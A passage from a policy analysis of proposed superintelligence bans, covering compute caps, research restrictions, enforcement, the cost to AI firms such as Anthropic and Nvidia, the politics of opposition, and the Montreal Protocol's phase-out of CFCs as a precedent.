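Apart from these offences, the British draft interferes little with current products. It puts no cap on compute, although the largest suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers. It lets a minister order a company to stop using a system whose precursor skills threaten national security, even if the company has broken no law. Such an order lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it. Work done wholly abroad is exempt, so an American company could train a model at home and sell it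 in Britain. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would probably have to change the most.

### Limiting compute

Scher and colleagues avoid arguments about skills by limiting training compute. In 2025 they set their cap at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what developers were already using to train models near the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025.

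The gap is almost certainly wider now. Few companies publish their training compute, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that it grows four- to fivefold a year for frontier models. If that growth has continued, a developer that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025 would be using roughly 30 to 45 times the cap by December 2026. This range is extrapolated from an open model, and the biggest companies probably use more.

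People could keep using all of these models, including those behind ChatGPT. Many of the models are free to download, so governments could not realistically recall them. But the companies could give them only modest upgrades, because the draft limits any further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. By its figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much computing in about ten weeks. A data centre with 100,000 of them, working equally efficiently, would take about 17 minutes.

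Smaller developers would need inspectors' approval, because the same sixteen chips would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A developer would first have to hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to be physically present and give written permission, which they could refuse. An approved run could use only techniques on an official list.

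The draft also covers hardware. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility, and three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. But if inspectors could not verify that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues expect that verification would at first require either continuous on-site inspection or a shutdown until monitoring technology matures. Companies could therefore keep running existing models only if the inspections worked.

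Some AI development would continue much as before. The draft allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and its technical authority could exempt some of them from the training cap.

Sanders introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, in March, six months before the superintelligence bill. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products, protected jobs and kept electricity bills down. The bill covers sites that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the heavy power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

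S. 4214 sets no limit on what a model can do or how much compute goes into it, so a company could train any model in its existing data centres. But the bill would stop work on half-finished sites and ban the export of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. It does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones might count as upgrading. AI chips typically last only a few years, and if owners could not replace them, the services people use now would gradually deteriorate.

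A construction ban would be much easier to enforce than the other proposals, because a company can hardly hide a large building site. It also has the least to do with superintelligence, since it would block a data centre for analysing medical scans, while a lab with enough existing capacity could continue towards superintelligence.

### Why a compute cap has to keep falling

Algorithmic progress steadily weakens a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite historical trends in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall at the same rate. After t years it would be:

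cap = 10^24 ÷ 3^t FLOP

The cap would fall below 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), when 3^t reaches 100. After five years 3^t is 243, so the cap would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The table shows how soon a small cluster could do the task, even if chips got no faster.

| Years of progress | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Time needed on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
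| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

Developers don't have to report training runs below the 10^22 line, so once the cap had fallen that far, a person could train a forbidden model on unmonitored hardware without telling anyone. After ten years, one H100 could train such a model in about five hours. Governments could lower the reporting line too, but they would then be supervising hobbyists and university laboratories.

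Leaving the cap at 10^24 FLOP would avoid all that surveillance, but models under the cap would keep getting more capable. After five years of progress, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that needed 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. Some of this progress has presumably happened already. If methods have improved at the historical rate since November 2025, the cap would have to be about 3 × 10^23 today to hold models to the capability that 10^24 allowed then. The drafters expected some progress before any agreement took effect and set the cap low partly for that reason.

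The threefold rate is an estimate, but a different rate would mainly change the date rather than the conclusion. The cap would reach 10^22 after 6.6 years if the compute needed fell twofold a year, and after 2.9 years if it fell fivefold. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up suggests that the historical rate may now be too low. If training methods alone improved at twice the historical pace, or ninefold a year, the cap would reach 10^22 after about two years.

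Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar breakthrough could undermine the cap with little warning. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start. The treaty's technical authority could lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

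This is why Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as compute. Their draft covers research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. An official body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit they are "not excited" about this. They expect little harm to other sciences but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI.

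The research rules might burden companies more than the cap. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train its models saves money even if it has no interest in superintelligence, and making chips faster is the core of Nvidia's business. Companies could still improve their products somewhat, because the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and other techniques that leave a trained model unchanged. A firm could presumably build better software around an old model. It is doubtful that this exception would last, because the commentary on the draft also counts improvements in how finished models run as algorithmic progress that governments would need to stop.

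### Outcomes or inputs?

A ban defined only by outcome can leave almost the whole industry unaffected, but it is hard to enforce before the harm is done because a model's abilities are hard to predict. The authorities must either wait for evidence or act on a guess. Testing the finished model comes too late if the model is already dangerous, and a trial would be pointless after a system had overpowered the army.

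A limit on inputs can be applied before a system exists, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance and inspectors can count chips. Since nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, the drafters set the limit well below the level they fear, so it also affects ordinary products.

Precursor skills lie somewhere in between. Evaluators can test for them well before a system is able to overthrow a government, so a rule based on them can take effect earlier than one based on the outcome. But customers want many of these skills, and evaluators can measure them only in a model that is at least partly built. The MIRI draft uses capability tests in a supporting role. Its inspectors could examine a model during an approved training run and pause the run if they saw something worrying.

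Critics also raise legal objections to these definitions. Reason complains that the American bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher might not know whether an experiment is legal until a court decides what "could lead to" superintelligence means. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

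Governments already punish potential harm when they prosecute drunk drivers who have hit nobody, and advocates of a ban think a superintelligence might leave no one able to prosecute afterward. Vagueness is a more serious objection to a ban than punishing potential harm, and the drafters have tried to deal with it in different ways.

Under ControlAI's proposal, ministers would have to make regulations specifying the precautions that developers must take, publish the evidence for them and keep the burden in proportion to the risk. An individual could escape conviction by showing that they did not intend to help build a superintelligence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A self-reporting scheme would protect people who disclosed accidents. These provisions would help companies that want to obey the law, though they would not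 know exactly what it required until ministers had written the regulations.

MIRI's draft sets numerical limits on training. Anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of those limits is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the model could have become. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes about wording. A company would know exactly whether it was complying, but a developer with no interest in superintelligence would also be breaking the law if it exceeded the limits without authorisation.

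Both solutions make the ban easier to enforce by extending it to things that companies do now. When advocates promise that a ban would affect only systems nobody has built, they are describing a ban that relies on the outcome definition alone, which none of these proposals does. Their claim that existing services could continue is more accurate. The MIRI and British drafts largely allow this, although they would stop or slow the improvements companies depend on to keep their customers.

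That promise also gets harder to keep as models improve. Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models legal partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. The sponsors of the American bill think models can already automate AI research. If they are right, a treaty signed today might have to restrict some of the services that MIRI's draft was meant to leave alone.

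## How much would a cap cost, and does an existing industry make a ban harder?

A cap would mainly stop AI companies from improving their models, so its cost to them depends on how much of their value comes from the growth investors expect rather than from their existing business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets less than a tenth of its value from its existing business, according to a simple calculation. Owners with that much to lose will make a ban harder to pass than the bans on Antarctic mining or human cloning. Enforcing it could be easier, because the AI industry has factories, data centres and published accounts, which an unbuilt technology lacks.

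### The money at stake

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of trading on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 December that the shares stood 45% above their offer price, which implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion.

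Anthropic's sales are far smaller. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but a profit of 15% of revenue excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

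OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. The company, which is still private, won't explain how it calculates that figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion.

NVIDIA, which designs the chips, earns much more than either of its famous customers. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. At that rate, the world spends at least $430 billion a year on equipping data centres, not counting buildings, electricity or other suppliers' chips.

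The companies have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). OpenAI has committed roughly $750 billion up to 2030, according to an investment newsletter (Sharp, 2026, *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*). Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*).

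Adding these figures together would count the same money several times, because an AI developer pays a data centre company, which pays Nvidia, which pays the factories that make its chips. Losses also spread from one company to the next. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Forlini attributed the falls partly to a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing and partly to turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had lost his job in a scandal.

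Many of the people who would lose from a cap never decided to invest in AI. In late 2025, Nvidia made up roughly 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a pension that tracked the index had that share of its money in one chip designer. Anthropic had not joined the index when it listed, but index funds will have to buy it once it does. Governments also own some of these assets. The United States agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic the same year.

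Jobs are a smaller part of the cost. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, while Walmart had 2.1 million. Scher remarked that companies try to win over a town by promising 200 jobs from a new data centre. Construction employs more people, but only for a year or two at each site. A cap would threaten a lot of wealth but comparatively few jobs, so the industry can't count on the kind of support that miners and car workers give their industries.

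The AI industry has ample money to fight a cap. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation and began with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. That is a large sum in politics, but the industry can easily afford it. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter, and 1% of that would cover the group's initial funding more than twice.

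### Nvidia and the CFC makers, like for like

Scher's $10 billion for the CFC market was presumably a year's sales, so the comparable figure is Nvidia's annual sales rather than its stock market value. Nvidia's sales were $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, an annual rate of $228 billion, and they have since doubled. The table compares the two industries' sales and assumes the $10 billion is for 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol. Since then, American consumer prices have almost tripled, and world output has grown from about $17 trillion to around $120 trillion.

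| Measure | CFCs | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales, Nvidia in late 2025 | $10 billion | $228 billion | 23 |
| Yearly sales, Nvidia in late 2026 | $10 billion | $463 billion | 46 |
| The same, in today's prices | $29 billion | $463 billion | 16 |
| Sales as a share of world output | 0.06% | 0.39% | about 6.5 |

Scher's guess of roughly thirtyfold is reasonable for sales. He gave the $10 billion only as an order of magnitude, so all four ratios could be several times too high or too low.

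Another way to compare CFCs with Nvidia is by market value. CFCs had no share price of their own, because large chemical companies sold them alongside many other products. If a buyer would have paid one or two times yearly sales, which is ordinary for a mature chemicals business, the whole CFC trade would have been worth $10 billion to $20 billion. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026, or 180 to 360 times as much. This ratio is much higher than the ratio of sales because Nvidia keeps more than half its revenue as profit and investors expect it to grow.

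The right comparison depends on what the cap restricts. If Nvidia could keep selling as many chips as it does now, the sales figures would be the better guide to what governments were asking the industry to give up. The more growth a cap prevents, the stronger the critics' case for the larger ratio.

### What are investors paying for?

A rough calculation separates Anthropic's present business from its expected growth. It is an illustration with round numbers, and no investor would value a company this crudely. Take the third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and multiply it by four to get $68 billion a year. Assume that Anthropic keeps 20% of this as profit forever and never grows. Investors want a yearly return on their money, called the discount rate, and here it is 10%. A constant profit is then worth the yearly amount divided by that rate:

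value = revenue × profit margin ÷ discount rate

= $68 billion × 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = $136 billion

That is about 8% of $1.75 trillion. If companies and consumers used today's models so much more that revenue quadrupled, the value would be $544 billion, or about 31%.

The same formula implies that Anthropic would need revenue of $875 billion a year now, nearly thirteen times the current rate, to be worth $1.75 trillion without further growth. If it took five years to get there and earned nothing on the way, it would need about $1.4 trillion a year by the end to compensate investors for the wait. People who buy shares at this price are therefore paying mostly for expected growth.

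The 20% margin is the weakest assumption. It is slightly generous for now, since Anthropic's adjusted margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. A cap might raise the margin, because a company barred from training a stronger model can stop spending money on trying. At a 40% margin, with revenue quadrupled, the business would be worth $1.09 trillion, or 62% of the valuation.

But a cap could also push prices down. If nobody may exceed a fixed level of capability, slower rivals will eventually reach it, including those who give their models away. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months. It also argues that customers stay for reasons other than benchmarks, since they have built Anthropic's coding tool deep into their own testing and compliance systems. Prices are already under some pressure, with cuts and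 discounts taking about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters.

The calculation leaves out two large items. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, and a cap would not take that away. Anthropic also has those commitments of $895 billion, which it made expecting growth. A company stuck at $68 billion a year could not meet them, so it would have to renegotiate or default, and its suppliers and landlords would bear part of the loss. A ban might excuse it from contracts for facilities that are useful only for a forbidden training run, but most data centres can also run existing models, so many of the contracts would probably remain binding.

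On paper, by contrast, Nvidia's value depends little on growth. Its net income of $65.3 billion a quarter comes to $261 billion a year. Even if that income never grew, at a 10% discount rate it would be worth $2.6 trillion, or 73% of Nvidia's value in November. But its customers buy chips at this pace because they expect to grow. If a cap ended that expectation, many would buy only enough to replace worn-out chips, and Nvidia's profits would fall below their current level.

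### Does the growth need stronger models?

Most of Anthropic's value may rest on growth, but a cap would eliminate only the growth that depends on stronger models. OpenAI's recent trouble seems at first to suggest that most growth does depend on them. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Landymore, then stayed flat for two months and ended up 20% below the company's expectations. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed this at least partly on a new model, GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked.

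But OpenAI's customers could switch to competitors, so its stall is weak evidence about what customers would spend if nobody's models improved. Forlini reported that Google's newest model was taking market share and that Anthropic was strong among businesses. A cap would hold all of these companies' models below the same limit. Anthropic's slowdown is weak evidence for the same reason. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thought the main reason was a period when its models compared badly with those of its rivals.

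There are reasons to expect a lot of growth from existing models. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the volume of text and data that customers process, with less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That revenue rises when customers give the same model more work. OpenAI told Fortune that the industry was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology" and that its advertising business was growing quickly. OpenAI had a flat quarter to explain and so had a reason to be optimistic, but advertising does not obviously need superintelligence. Businesses may also take a long time to make full use of existing models, as they did with electricity. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to reorganise around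 electric motors and get the full benefit.

But today's models can't do some work, no matter how often a customer runs them, and investors are presumably paying for the prospect of much of that work too. It's hard to separate growth due to wider use from growth due to better models, because each recent quarter of rapid adoption has also brought new models. The fourfold increase in the illustration could be far too low or far too high.

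As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster. A rule that really bound every developer would remove the danger of falling behind competitors, so a company could find a worldwide cap easier to accept than a national one.

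Shareholders' losses are also a poor measure of what the public would lose. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and that the rest goes mostly to customers through lower prices and better products. If that held for AI, a trillion dollars of lost profits would come with tens of trillions in lost benefits, far more than the small cost that MIRI's supporters describe. But AI may differ from the average past innovation, and existing models would still deliver their benefits under a cap. Advocates would add that preventing human extinction is worth more than any of these sums.

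### Who would fight a cap?

The objection to the usual precedents assumes that people who would lose money from a ban will stop it. Political scientists and economists have several theories about when such people succeed.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Members of the large group benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others. If a cap were worth $1,000 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people, it would be worth $8.2 trillion in total, more than Nvidia and Anthropic combined. But one person's donation would make no visible difference, so few people would donate. A handful of companies could easily agree to fund a campaign against the cap. Olson's theory predicts that they would lobby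 harder than the public even if the public had more to gain.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits. When both are spread thinly, as with a ban on something nobody sells, a policy can pass once most people think it is a good idea. When the costs fall on a few firms and the benefits on everyone, Wilson expected it to pass only if a skilled campaigner stirred up the public, often with the help of a scandal or a crisis. His example was the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose attacks on the car industry led to the American safety law of 1966. A cap on AI belongs in this category, so it would probably need an alarming event that people blamed on AI.

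Wilson's theory also implies that after a cap passes, the public will lose interest, while the industry will keep its lobbyists and supply much of the information that regulators rely on. Many laws can survive this, but a compute threshold would have to keep falling, and each reduction would give the industry another chance to resist with fewer people watching.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody then knows enough about its harm to say what should change. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and other technologies depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma implies that governments will usually act late. Superintelligence is an unusually bad case because the industry that might build it is already large while the danger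 is still a forecast. Waiting for better evidence would make a cap more expensive each year, as companies turned signed contracts into finished data centres.

If investors expected a cap, this process could slow. As with mining in Antarctica, legal uncertainty might discourage them from financing the largest training sites. There is little sign of that so far. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's investors worried about a crackdown by the next Congress, but they still paid more than the company first asked.

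Owners should also fight harder when they have fewer other uses for their property. The economist Oliver Williamson called an asset specific if it loses most of its value outside its present use. Jeffry Frieden, a political scientist, argued that owners of such assets lobby hardest because they can't easily move into another business. The AI industry is mixed by this standard. Programmers can find other work, data centres can host ordinary software, and AI chips can run existing models if the law lets them.

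The design of a cap can change how much it costs. Scher described enforcing a cap by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. Large training runs would become very inefficient because the groups need to exchange updates constantly, but answering customers' questions needs little communication between groups and could continue. The owner would therefore keep most of a working data centre. Scher stressed that the research was at an early stage and that better methods of training across separate sites could defeat the limit. However a cap is designed, it can't preserve the part of Anthropic's share price that reflects models the company would never be allowed to build.

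Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale gave more attention to the other side of the contest in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They described climate politics as a struggle between owners of assets that cause warming, such as coal plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal houses. Policy and the changing climate both alter the value of these assets. Colgan, Green and Hale predicted that each side would fight harder as its assets came closer to losing all their value, and that power would shift as one side grew poorer.

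AI already threatens the livelihoods of some workers, including translators, illustrators and programmers, which gives them their own reasons to join a campaign against it. Similar alliances have worked before, as when American limits on child labour gained support during the Great Depression because adults wanted the jobs. But people who fear for their work may be satisfied with job protection or payment for copied material, neither of which would stop anyone building a superintelligence.

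Extinction doesn't fit the theory so well, because nobody suffers a loss in advance that they could complain about. A family on the coast sees its insurance premium rise long before its house floods. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had told investors a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could pay. If insurers can't cover the risk, people can't learn of it from rising premiums. The risk also threatens the owners of the assets that create it. Anthropic stated in the same prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still bought $81 billion of the shares.

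In all these theories, wealth is a source of political power, but American governments have still acted against rich AI companies. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence department declared the company a risk to national security. One court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but another upheld the declaration in September. The episode suggests that being worth a trillion dollars, or close to it, won't protect a company from a determined president. It isn't evidence that Washington would impose a cap, because the government was punishing Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used.

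### An industry that inspectors can find

A cap on AI could begin with a short list of companies and their suppliers, whereas a ban on an unbuilt technology has to cover anyone who might try to build it, in places nobody can list.

Inspectors would have the fewest sites to watch if they monitored chip factories. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs. Scher estimated that about three factories in the world produce the core processors in these chips, though he called this speculative and hard to check. If he is roughly right, inspectors at about three sites could count every new chip as it left the factory. Nobody could have listed every site capable of human cloning, because cloning needs little more than the equipment of a fertility clinic.

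Large data centres are also hard to hide. One of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a sizeable town. Companies usually announce where they are building because they want the credit for investing. Scher was less sure about small sites. He hoped most owners would obey a law requiring them to register their chips, since the chips are expensive and few individuals own many. He also expected employees to report some of the companies that didn't comply.

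The stock market listing also makes Anthropic easier to watch. A public company must publish regular accounts, and its executives can be punished for misleading investors. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus how much computing it had agreed to buy and that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A regulator trying to restrict automated AI research would otherwise have needed an inspection or a whistleblower to learn that. Outside shareholders may have less influence than their investment would normally give them. According to Mowshowitz, a special share will let the founders largely control the company for as long as they choose, so they could accept a cap that other shareholders disliked or oppose one that other shareholders wanted.

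Olson's argument applies here too. A cap is easier to enforce when there are only a few companies to inspect, but it is also harder to pass because those companies are well placed to organise against it.

The industry is becoming less concentrated, however. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to operators of the very largest data centres and $47.5 billion to smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. The growth rates listed by secwatch.observer imply that the largest operators' share fell from about 69% to 56% over the same period. Inspectors could still count chips as they leave the factory, but they would have to track them to more and more buyers. Some AI chips also come from other companies. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data centre processors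 to China. Developers there increasingly use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, which inspectors could count only with Beijing's permission.

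## Why did the phase-out of CFCs succeed, and would its conditions hold for AI?

Governments ended CFC production because they set a binding timetable for a few large chemical companies, and because those companies, including DuPont, expected to make money from the replacements. The AI industry also has few leading producers, and a treaty's members could pressure outsiders by refusing to sell them chips. But the leading AI developers have no comparable replacement to sell. Under a superintelligence ban, today's AI could satisfy most customers, but rivals could soon match the leading developers' products.

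CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, expanded foam and cleaned circuit boards. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year, about a quarter of Scher's figure. The gap in size between CFCs and AI may therefore be even wider than his comparison implies.

### How the treaty worked

Diplomats adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It limits what each country produces and consumes. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (PacLII, 1987) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. Officials could calculate consumption from the records of chemical plants and customs offices, without tracking millions of refrigerators.

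The original wording of UNEP's *Article 2* required a freeze at 1986 levels, then cuts of 20% and 50%, but set no date for reaching zero. Members tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) sets out the London changes, and UNEP's *Article 2A* gives the final dates.

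| Cut from 1986 level | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 75% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 85% | – | January 1997 | – |
| 100% | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits without a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals could impose a deeper cut on everyone, including those who voted against it. MIRI's draft treaty on AI would also need its limits lowered often, but either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction.

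Trade rules put pressure on countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing listed products that contained them. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs, which could have included most electronics. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by meeting the limits and reporting its data. The rules gave countries a reason to join and stopped factories from escaping the limits by moving abroad. Brack, who studied these trade measures, found that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

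Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem. Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that an Indian diplomat had said to him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution" (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, according to the Clinton White House. In London, richer countries also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change. The fund began with $240 million (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2008).

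World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021). *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* projected that production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty.

### Why the producers gave in

Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s, and CFCs accounted for only 3% of DuPont's sales, according to an account quoted in the forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?*. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) interviewed company officials and reported in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity.

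DuPont fought restrictions at first. In the mid-1970s it warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. But shoppers were already turning against aerosols, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. That left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. By the mid-1980s the two main CFCs were a large but not very profitable business.

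The replacements for CFCs looked more profitable than CFCs themselves. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition, because they were harder to make. Customers could afford the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But few would pay it while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

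DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, whereas an international treaty would bind its European competitors too. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls, although they had in mind controls much milder than a 50% cut. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont decided within a week to stop making CFCs, and called for a worldwide phase-out that went further than the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company didn't need to, because it had settled on its commercial strategy in 1986.

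DuPont did not get everything it hoped for. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or did without cleaning, and AT&T adopted a solvent derived from citrus fruit. Congress taxed the windfall profits that CFC makers earned as supplies shrank. It also limited HCFCs, one of the two main families of replacements, because they still did some harm to ozone. An AI company that was offered a market for "safe" products in return for accepting a cap would have to worry about similar surprises.

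The American government had reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. Sunstein reports an official estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimate, acting alone would have brought 38% of those benefits, or $1,373 billion, at no extra cost.

### Did the substitutes or the treaty come first?

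If good substitutes for CFCs were ready by 1987, the Montreal Protocol mostly confirmed a change that was already under way, and it is a poor precedent for banning a technology that has no substitute. But if the treaty prompted companies to develop the substitutes, governments might be able to cap AI before anyone knows what will replace the forbidden systems.

Sunstein takes the first view, attributing the American industry's change of position in 1986 to apparent progress on substitutes. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement, as early as 1980. This order of events also fits the economist Scott Barrett's theory that countries will agree to a treaty only if it costs them little compared with what they gain. On that theory, the Montreal Protocol could not have required much more than countries would have done anyway.

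Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, says it is simply wrong that substitutes for CFCs were readily available. According to his reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. Producers stopped working on them when the threat of regulation faded soon afterwards. DuPont had done no further research by mid-1986, when it gave the same assessment to an American government workshop. The important breakthroughs began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to halve CFC production.

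Benedick, who had negotiated the treaty and might be expected to give it credit, also told the Senate that the 1987 targets were at first beyond the best available technology. But DuPont's position statement supports him. The company complained that neither the market nor regulation had given it enough reason to commercialise substitutes, and estimated that with the right incentives it could supply them in volume in about five years.

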